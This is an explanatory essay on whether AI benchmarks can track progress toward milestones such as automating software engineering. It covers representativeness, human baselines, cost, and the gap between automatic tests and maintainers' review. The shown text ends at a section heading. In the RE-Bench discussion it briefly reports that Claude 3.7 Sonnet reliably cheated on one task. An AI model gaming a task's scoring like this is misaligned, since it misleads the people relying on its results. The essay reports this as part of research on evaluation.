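# What makes an AI capability benchmark good enough to track progress toward a milestone

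## What it means for a benchmark to track a milestone

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and developers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, and others consist of programming jobs that take a skilled person hours or days. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release new models. Forecasters extrapolate these scores to estimate when AI will reach a milestone, which is a capability that matters outside the test, such as doing all the work of a software engineer. Whether a benchmark can support such a forecast depends on how well it measures progress toward that particular milestone, and the same benchmark can do this well for one milestone and poorly for another.

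### Benchmarks, milestones and task length

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a benchmark as a test dataset and a performance metric that together represent a task or range of tasks. In *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?*, a Stanford University policy brief, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) use a definition that also requires a community of researchers to have adopted the dataset and metric as a shared way to compare methods.

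SWE-bench, a well-known test of coding ability, shows how the parts fit together. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains, each task starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. Their solution came with unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves correctly. Some of these tests fail before the change and pass after it. The AI system receives the code and the issue, writes its own change, and succeeds if the tests pass. After finding that some of the original tasks were hard or impossible to solve, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to release SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks.

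*Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* defines milestones as specific capabilities on the path from present systems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work. Forecasters have written precise definitions of software milestones. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes a "superhuman coder", an AI system that a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run in 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, with each copy doing the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a somewhat weaker milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Neither definition comes with a test that anyone can quickly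 run on a new model, so forecasters turn to benchmarks.

Many of these forecasts measure progress in human working time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, regardless of how long the AI takes. Lifland and Jurkovic calculated that AI systems were, on average, roughly five times as fast as people on tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks. A system's time horizon is the task length at which researchers estimate it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that popularised the measure, found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long as those at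 50%.

One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months later, explained that a time horizon of five hours means the AI can replace five hours of continuous human labour half the time, not that it can work alone for five hours. He also stressed that the estimates are very rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work.

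A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. That maximum may be below 100%, because a few tasks may have faulty tests or unclear instructions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, and a speaker in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that even very good benchmarks last only a year or two. Since so many benchmarks saturate before the milestones are reached, saturation alone cannot be the signal forecasters want.

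### One benchmark, two milestones

Suppose the milestone is an AI that fixes small, well-described bugs in established open-source Python projects, so that the project's own tests pass. SWE-bench Verified suits this milestone because its tasks are bugs of this kind and it scores each fix by running the project's tests. The main worry would be contamination, which means that the tasks or their answers are in a model's training data, since the projects and their past fixes are public.

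The same 500 tasks are weak evidence of progress toward the Automated Coder. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, counted SWE-bench Verified among the best public tests of AI coding agents, but found it limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar repositories. Professional engineers also decide what to build, design large systems, agree on changes with colleagues and write code that other people will have to maintain. Unit tests do not check whether code is easy to maintain. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often produced code that worked but was not easy to use as it stood, because of thin test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. The sample was small and the agents dated from early 2025, so the size of the shortfall may have changed, but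 a scoring rule that checks only how code behaves will still pass work that an employer would send back.

### From saturation to the milestone

Forecasters would like to extrapolate rising benchmark scores, predict that the benchmark will soon saturate, and conclude that the milestone is near. Lifland and Jurkovic made an unusually explicit version of this argument in April 2025. They used RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks such as making model-training code run faster. They chose it for its relevance to AI research, its high performance ceiling and its human comparison data.

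A rise in scores has to reflect a rise in ability at the tasks. Luck, cheating, memorised answers and changes in how hard developers try can all change scores without a change in ability. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks for such reasons. On one, a system could succeed by chance if it submitted the best of several attempts. On the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated, and METR had not managed to prompt it to attempt the task without cheating.

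Scores then have to keep rising to the ceiling at a pace forecasters can estimate. That requires enough scores over time to show a trend, and some idea of where the ceiling is. RE-Bench has no fixed top score, so Lifland and Jurkovic chose 1.5 as the saturation level when the best system scored about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores over time and estimated saturation in 2026. Changing the assumed upper limit by 0.25 shifted the date by around half a year, which is a tolerable error for this kind of forecast.

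Saturation must also correspond to a known level of ability, which human scores provided for RE-Bench. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. A score of 1.5 would beat about 95% of the human attempts, and Lifland and Jurkovic judged it close to what the best person would average. But they expected systems at this level to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks.

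An AI that does the benchmark's tasks that well may still fall short of the milestone. *Devising ML Metrics*, the Center for AI Safety's guide to building benchmarks, warns that solving a benchmark does not mean solving the underlying problem. To estimate the gap, Lifland and Jurkovic listed what a superhuman coder must do beyond RE-Bench and estimated how many months each addition would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch did the same. The table gives the median estimates in months, with 80% intervals in brackets.

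| What the milestone adds to saturated RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, with clear instructions and tests supplied | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Only a vague description, and no tests supplied | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
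| The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Far lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

The medians add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 42 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch, though summing medians gives only a crude total. Most of the wait comes after saturation, in a period that RE-Bench does not measure. Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data on task length and cost, but estimated the other rows much less rigorously. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment, and in December 2025 they replaced it with a new model.

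Forecasters also disagree about what time horizon would mark a milestone. In the same forecast, Lifland's median for the horizon that a superhuman coder would need on METR's kind of task was 10 years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. They were using the same trend line, but their estimates of where the milestone lay on it differed by a factor of 80. The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks, which adds to the uncertainty. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay on recent progress in software engineering (SWE), estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times higher on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, it estimates a horizon two or three times lower than on METR's. These are one researcher's estimates, but if they are even roughly right, a system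 could saturate a benchmark of very long tasks and still fail at much shorter ones that a company needs done.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls it unclear which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Its forecasters now give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, because the value that would mark the milestone is easier to state; one of them puts it at 20. But present uplift is less certain than the present time horizon, which is easier to measure. The evidence he cites on uplift ranges from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. A benchmark that was both measurable and clearly tied to the milestone would be very useful.

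### Six criteria

Six properties of a benchmark affect whether this reasoning holds. Two of them concern what a score means. The first is representativeness, which is how closely the tasks and scoring match the work that defines the milestone. The more representative a benchmark is, the better evidence its saturation gives that the milestone has been reached. The second is a human baseline, a measured record of how well and how fast people do the same tasks under stated conditions. A baseline helps translate a score into a level of ability, and a time horizon requires one because it is expressed in the time people take to do the tasks.

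A benchmark's scores also need to be precise. Test-retest reliability is how closely scores agree when the same system takes the same benchmark again. High reliability supports the claim that a higher score reflects a better system. A continuous score rises in small steps as performance improves, whereas a pass-or-fail score can stay at zero until a system can do nearly the whole task. Continuous scores therefore support extrapolation toward saturation, because they can show a trend while pass-or-fail scores are still zero.

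Tracking progress requires a record of scores, which low cost and high prestige help to maintain. The cost of building and running a benchmark limits how many tasks it has, how many systems are tested on it and how often the tests are repeated. Prestige gives developers a reason to run the benchmark, try hard on it and publish their results. If there are too few results, or developers put in little effort, the trend may reflect who took the test and how hard they tried.

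Strength on one criterion does not make up for weakness on another. A benchmark can be cheap, precise and famous and still fail to measure progress toward the milestone because it tests the wrong work. The Center for AI Safety compares a benchmark's qualities to factors in a multiplication, since one deficient quality may be enough to keep the benchmark from having any impact. Benchmark builders also have to trade these qualities against each other. METR's researcher lists realism, diversity, the cost of construction and the cost of each run as considerations that conflict.

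Other lists overlap with this one. *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, asks whether the tasks represent the work people want AI to help with, whether there is room for improvement, whether the answers have leaked into training data, whether repeated runs are simple and cheap, and whether the scoring is robust. The questions about leaks and scoring fit under representativeness here, since a remembered answer is poor evidence about new work. The piece's list omits human baselines and prestige, which matter more to a forecaster than to someone choosing a coding tool.

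The most detailed checklist is BetterBench, the framework behind the Stanford brief. Reuel and colleagues compiled 46 good practices from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, covering a benchmark's life from design to retirement. They scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion. Some of their findings bear directly on precision and cost. Most of the benchmarks gave users no way to tell real differences from noise, and 17 of the 24 lacked easy-to-run scripts for replicating the original results. But many of the criteria concern matters such as whether the documentation names a licence or whether users can give feedback. The brief defines a high-quality benchmark as one that is interpretable, usable and clear about its purpose and scope, but that purpose doesn't have to involve a milestone.

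BetterBench gave GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 10.9 for usability and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 5.0, the lowest of all. That gap is no reason to prefer GPQA for forecasting the automation of software engineering, because both are multiple-choice tests and neither involves writing code. A collection of realistic engineering projects with clumsy scripts and no stated licence would lose marks under BetterBench but could still track that milestone better than either.

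## Representativeness of the tasks

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of work, while a milestone describes a much larger population of work. The sample is representative if it contains the same kinds of tasks as that population, in similar proportions, under similar working conditions and with the same standard of success.

Statisticians get representative samples by drawing at random. A benchmark builder could in principle draw randomly from everything that the engineers at an AI company did last year, but builders usually take the tasks they can find, run and grade. The number of usable tasks can also depend on the tester's equipment. The scores on Epoch AI's results page for *SWE-bench Verified* cover 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that Epoch AI has validated on its own infrastructure.

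Even a random sample of a job's tasks can mislead when the milestone is an AI that does the whole job. Suppose 90% of an engineer's tasks are routine fixes and 10% are design decisions. A system that never makes a good design decision could score 90% on a benchmark with the same proportions, and the company would still need the engineer. To track full automation, forecasters need enough tasks of each important kind and a separate score for each kind.

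### Difficulty, realism and construct validity

Making a benchmark harder does not make it more representative. Programming contests include problems that most professional engineers could not solve, but few engineers regularly work on such problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that some benchmark builders keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which makes AI look weaker relative to people than it is.

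Representativeness depends on the whole set of tasks, so a benchmark can be unrepresentative even if each task is realistic. Every bug in SWE-bench Verified is real, for example, but the set is still a narrow sample of software engineering. Artificial tasks can sometimes cover part of the work well. METR wrote 66 tiny tasks, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, to represent the small decisions engineers make throughout the day.

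Construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, is how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides it into several kinds. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of what is being measured, and ecological validity concerns the test's relevance to real settings. Both overlap with representativeness. But a test can have high construct validity for Python bug fixing and still represent the Automated Coder's work poorly.

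Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the purpose. Builders often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of cases they took all their items from readily accessible datasets, and only 7.0% of benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling. The reviewers give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's good score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

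Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. These figures cover language model benchmarks in general, only 5.7% of which concerned code generation, and the review ends before the recent growth in long software tasks. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. Still, Bean and colleagues defined complete real-world tasks generously, giving the example of writing a single correct database query. Far fewer than 10% of the benchmarks can have contained anything like a software engineer's whole job.

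### What software benchmarks leave out

Most software benchmarks give the AI a complete description of what to build. One task in METR's August 2025 study was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. The request included the function's name, its three arguments and a link to related code. An engineer at a company may instead start with a customer's complaint that emoji look broken, and then has to work out what to build and whether it is worth building.

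Benchmark tasks also require little context. METR's time-horizon paper defines context as information that experienced employees use but that is not in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. For example, the maintainer of a program remembers earlier bugs, knows where things are in the code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designed its tasks so that a skilled outsider could do them from the instructions.

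None of METR's tasks involves working with or competing against anyone else. Few require the careful use of a limited resource, and the environment usually stays the same unless the AI changes it. A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, partly because METR wanted to limit the expected cost of collecting human attempts. An AI that breaks its test environment four times and then succeeds can get the same score as one that succeeds immediately, although at a company any of those errors might have deleted customers' data.

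METR scores all of its tasks automatically, which contributes to some of the other omissions. A program can grade a solution only if the task's builder has decided beforehand what form the solution will take and what counts as success. This tends to rule out open-ended tasks and tasks that require the engineer to weigh one benefit against another.

Most of these omissions probably make AI look more capable than it would be at real work. But Lifland and Jurkovic mention that the automatic scoring in some of METR's tasks is unrealistically strict, which would make those tasks harder than their real counterparts.

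### Automatic tests against human review

Researchers can isolate the effect of automatic grading by scoring the same code in two ways. METR did this in its study of 18 open-source tasks. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a project with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has 100,000. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness, the software that provides a model with tools, memory and instructions. The model could not see the tests that would grade its work.

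Its code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that the project could merge none of them into its main code without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the existing tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do a whole task.

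Problems with documentation, formatting and test coverage were about as common in the submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. There were few submissions, so this only weakly suggests that the tests gave almost no information about these qualities. The study was also limited because the reviewers did not maintain the projects, both projects have unusually high standards, and METR spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions.

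In a later and larger comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this disagreement among reviewers, METR expressed the AI acceptance rates as a percentage of the human rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

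On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below those from the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. The result barely changed when METR also counted as successes the patches that maintainers thought were more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

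The human solutions to these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier study, so the shortfall also appears on small tasks. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better code. Each model had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. A milestone such as the Automated Coder requires the ability to respond to review, which SWE-bench Verified does not measure.

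Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard as well. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes written by coding agents and merged by maintainers. Nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests to check, the fix's tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

Reviewers may also judge AI code more harshly than human code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation when it had already passed automatic checks. For refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does), 146 respondents rated the AI's change lower than a person's, and 21 rated it higher. METR's maintainers did not know who had written each patch, so this attitude is unlikely to explain much of the gap, unless they could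 recognise AI code by its style.

Merge rates from everyday use show a narrower difference. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' performance improvements and 65% of people's. The median time to merge was 2.65 hours for people and 0.03 hours for agents, or just under two minutes, which leaves little time for careful review. Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent, probably the ones it does well. A controlled review with hidden authorship is better evidence about a benchmark, even though it is further from daily practice.

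### Context and messiness

To test the effect of context, METR gave a few real problems from one of its own code repositories to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and outside contractors, then compared the results with the times of the code's maintainers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before it could be merged.

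The AI systems succeeded about as often as METR would have predicted from the contractors' times, and less often than it would have predicted from the maintainers' times. The simplest problem for the maintainers, adding comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes, but the AI systems failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at it. The contractors often did not know the tools the code relied on. The AI systems knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the codebase.

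If this result generalises, a time horizon of one hour covers tasks that take a newcomer an hour and an experienced maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. That matters for a milestone about replacing employees, who mostly work on code they know. But the evidence is weak, because METR has contractors' times for only four problems. Lifland and Jurkovic also expect familiarity to matter less on longer tasks, since a newcomer has time to become familiar with the code.

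METR studied the other omissions by measuring what it calls messiness. Its researchers listed 16 features that they expected to make real tasks harder than benchmark tasks, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or an environment that changes during the work. They gave each of METR's longer tasks one point for every feature it had. Among tasks that took people equally long, AI systems did worse on the messier ones. The systems had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information for themselves. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file explaining how to use a piece of software, but the models typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error.

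METR's tasks are also far less messy than the harder kinds of real work. Their average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The study can therefore show that some messiness lowers performance, but it has no data on tasks as messy as those that may determine whether AI can take over a whole job.

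### Adding time for what the benchmark omits

Forecasters can accept that a benchmark is unrepresentative and try to estimate how much its omissions matter. Lifland and Jurkovic used a version of this method, which they called "benchmarks-and-gaps", for one of the forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman coders arrive in 2027.

The method starts from the date when RE-Bench saturates and adds the forecasters' estimates of the months needed for each further requirement. Each step keeps the requirements of the one before, so AI has to complete them in order. A simulation draws a time for each step and adds them up. Long times tend to occur together, because the forecasters thought that if one step was hard, the others probably would be too. The simulation also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and for companies having better internal systems than the ones they release.

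Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2032. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model and his median moved to 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2095. He gave this method considerably more weight than a plain extrapolation of time horizons, because he thought it useful to model the omissions explicitly.

The individual estimates were rough, including the one for the step from checkable tasks to tasks without supplied feedback. RE-Bench lets an AI check its score while it works. Agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so they may depend heavily on feedback that real work seldom provides. Lifland guessed that removing this feedback would set progress back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10, because RE-Bench without a score would still be easier to judge than most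 vague work. He then took 10 to 50% of the result, because systems that had completed the earlier steps would already have learned much of what they needed. His final range was 0.8 to 45 months.

Jurkovic also looked at METR's messiness ratings. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best system succeeded on the messier half at a rate that AI had passed on the less messy half 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the delay was 7 months. This is a sensible way to estimate the delay from something a benchmark leaves out, but it covers only the degree of messiness in METR's tasks. FutureSearch's median estimate for the same step was much longer, partly because its forecasters expected AI to need to keep track of the changing and unclear wishes of many people in an organisation.

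Critics of the forecast objected that people are bad at foreseeing which abilities a job requires. In the past, when AI closed the gaps people had listed, they discovered new ones. The critics added that the list omitted the ability to generate new ideas. One of the forecast's authors replied that, with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding. He conceded that people had once thought chess would require general intelligence, and that this history deserved attention. He also doubted that new ideas were very necessary for superhuman coding. The definition of superhuman coding supports that view, since it covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

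The forecast includes an allowance for anything overlooked, which formally addresses the objection, but nobody has data from which to estimate that allowance. METR's study of automatic tests, published four months after the forecast, found problems with documentation and maintainability that do not fit neatly under any of the named steps. These problems may turn out to be quick to fix, but they are the kind of omission the critics had in mind, and a forecaster who had added a step for them in April 2025 would have had to guess its size.

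### Whether a constant bias would be harmless

An unrepresentative benchmark might still be useful if it exaggerated AI's ability by the same amount every year, because the trend in its scores would still be right. METR's time-horizon paper gives an example starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, AI would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

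A large bias matters even when it is constant. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, but about six months on real work. He attributed the difference to the omissions in METR's tasks and to weaker human comparisons. This 20-fold difference is a little over four doublings, or about 2.6 years at the doubling time in METR's example. A forecaster must know the size of the bias to correct for it, but Lifland's 80% interval for the ten-year figure ran from one month to 1,200 years.

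Some evidence suggests that the bias is stable. When METR split its tasks in half by messiness, performance improved at similar rates on both halves, and progress on the messier half showed no sign of levelling off. But the comparison only covers tasks with messiness scores up to 8 out of 16, and the paper does not rule out slower progress on the tasks that automating software jobs would require.

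Other benchmarks have given different trends for the same period. Using models from 2024, METR estimated a doubling time of 143 days on its own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference may come from how the two benchmarks measure task length. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long an engineer with some knowledge of the code would need. Those estimates differed most from contractors' times on the easiest tasks. An error that varies with difficulty changes the slope of the trend, because models move from easy tasks to hard ones as they improve.

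METR's 2026 comparison provides a direct test, since it has both automatic scores and maintainers' decisions for models released over more than a year. The table gives the average gap between the two and its growth rate, with standard errors in brackets. A negative growth rate means the gap shrank.

| Data | Average gap (percentage points) | Growth of the gap (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the human rate | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
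| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn tasks only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx tasks only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap appears in every row, but it does not grow in every row. METR calls the evidence for a widening gap weak, and the errors are wide enough to fit a constant gap and a quickly growing one equally well. Whether the gap counts as constant also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If maintainers always accepted half of the patches that passed, a rise in the automatic score from 40% to 80% would widen the gap from 20 points to 40 but leave the ratio unchanged.

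This bias may grow because developers increasingly train models with automatic scoring. Progress may therefore be fastest on tasks that a program can grade, which benchmark builders also prefer. METR raised this possibility in 2025, but noted that agents were also making some progress on documentation and code quality, and that AI judges might eventually provide a training signal for such work. If they do, performance on tasks that are harder to check could improve at a similar pace, but later.

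If a benchmark's bias is stable, the trend in its scores can still show progress, but only until the scores approach saturation. Once almost every patch passes the tests, the automatic score can barely rise, whether maintainers would accept half of those patches or nearly all of them. Forecasters then have to rely on the level of the score, which the bias distorts.

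## Cost of building and running a benchmark

Making a benchmark more representative usually makes it more expensive. Realistic tasks take experts longer to write and AI systems longer to attempt, and if no program can check the results, a person has to review them. A benchmark could closely match the work a milestone describes and still cost too much to run often enough to show a trend.

Benchmark developers pay for four things: writing and checking the tasks, running AI systems on them, grading the outputs, and calendar time, meaning the delay before the benchmark produces usable scores. A simple formula covers everything except the delay:

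total cost = building cost + models × repeats × tasks × (cost per run + cost per grading)

A run is one attempt by one system at one task, and repeats are the number of times each system attempts each task. Suppose a developer tests 10 models on 50 tasks with five repeats, at $100 a run, and a program grades the outputs for almost nothing. The 2,500 runs cost $250,000, excluding the cost of building the benchmark. If a person graded each output for $50 instead, the total would rise to $375,000.

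The formula uses one average price for all models, but prices differ widely. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of AI agents on long research and development tasks, estimated mean costs per task from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. Estimating each model's cost separately and adding up the results would give a more accurate budget.

### Building the tasks

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost roughly $100,000 to build. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, attributes its relatively long life partly to the effort put into it. Several experts reviewed each question, and they tried one another's questions to confirm that, for example, physicists found the chemistry hard. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, a later collection of difficult academic questions, were paid $500,000 in prizes, according to one contributor's account in Economist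 Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity’s Last Exam*. Anyone whose question was accepted was also offered co-authorship, and more than 1,000 people became co-authors, so the prize money doesn't reflect all the labour involved.

Long software tasks can cost far more. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) gives a hypothetical estimate for 1,000 programming tasks that each take an engineer 60 hours to create. At a salary of $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, each task costs $15,000 and the whole set $15 million. Replacing a third of the tasks every year, as models master them, adds $5 million a year. Heiner works for Surge, a company that supplies expert-made data and so benefits if people expect good tasks to be expensive. Most agent benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 tasks, but even 50 tasks at this price would cost $750,000, three times the running cost in the example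 above.

Heiner also describes how the usual ways of saving money can lower quality. Public material is cheap but risks contamination. Cheaper workers may lack the expertise to write a meaningful challenge. AI can also write tasks, but Heiner worries that these tasks will reproduce the models' limits.

Some developers have nevertheless automated much of the work. Generating one candidate task for *EnactToM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reason about what others know, cost $0.74, but most candidates failed the quality checks, so each accepted task cost $9.70. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) made 30 much longer tasks from working scientific and engineering software. In each task, the AI has to write a program that behaves like the original software. The method runs the original in many scenarios, shows the AI the results of six, and keeps three for grading.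 Using the original to supply the correct answers removes a large part of the cost. It also gives every task a precise target, which much real engineering work lacks.

### Running and grading

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project runs agents on many benchmarks under standard conditions. It began with nine models and nine benchmarks, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

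Costs on individual benchmarks can be much higher or lower than that average. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in business software, and *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tests them on websites. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the costs of agents on a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate machine learning papers from scratch. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), models try to settle open mathematical conjectures associated with Paul Erdős. The table gives the total cost of testing one system once, and the cost per task calculated from that total.

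| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost per system | Cost per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench | 555 | $4.77 to $191 | $0.01 to $0.34 | *CRM-Agent-Bench* |
| WebArena-Pro | 300 | $166 to about $800 | $0.55 to $2.70 | *WebArena-Pro* |
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 50 | $163 (median), $1,600 (highest) | $3.26 (median), $32 (highest) | Ndzomga |
| PaperBench | 20 | about $9,500 | about $475 | Hugging Face |
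| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | about $20,000 | about $300 | Adamczewski and Bloom |

These figures come from different models and years, and the CRM-Agent-Bench costs leave out grading, so only the large differences are meaningful. A higher cost also does not always reflect a better system. On CRM-Agent-Bench, Claude Opus 5 cost 40 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna but scored only two percentage points higher.

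FrontierMath Erdős has the clearest budget of these benchmarks. Each model gets one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, and an attempt ends when the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures within the budget, and four other models settled none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all its attempts, Astra settled five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000.

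One of those five shows how much a score can depend on prices. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers' software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Astra disproved one conjecture during the official run, but the researchers disqualified the result when the real prices came out, because it had cost $405 and the limit was $300. At Sol's prices, the same work would have counted. A fixed dollar budget therefore measures ability and price together, and scores could rise over time just because prices fell.

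Grading costs vary as much as running costs. An AI judge graded WebArena-Pro's coding agents on all 300 tasks for less than $4. On PaperBench, an attempt at one paper cost about $400 with OpenAI's o1, and grading it cost $66 with the small o3-mini model as judge. With o1 as judge, grading would have cost about $830, twice as much as the attempt. *Video2World* (2026), in which coding agents turn videos into interactive simulations, needed about 286 hours of GPU time for grading, in addition to roughly $9,700 in model fees.

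Expert human grading is harder to scale. First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, had thirty referees review 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Every new system would need the same kind of review. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by requiring proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check proofs. This requirement excludes problems that are difficult to state in Lean, and a model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it gets no credit.

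### What each saving does to the score

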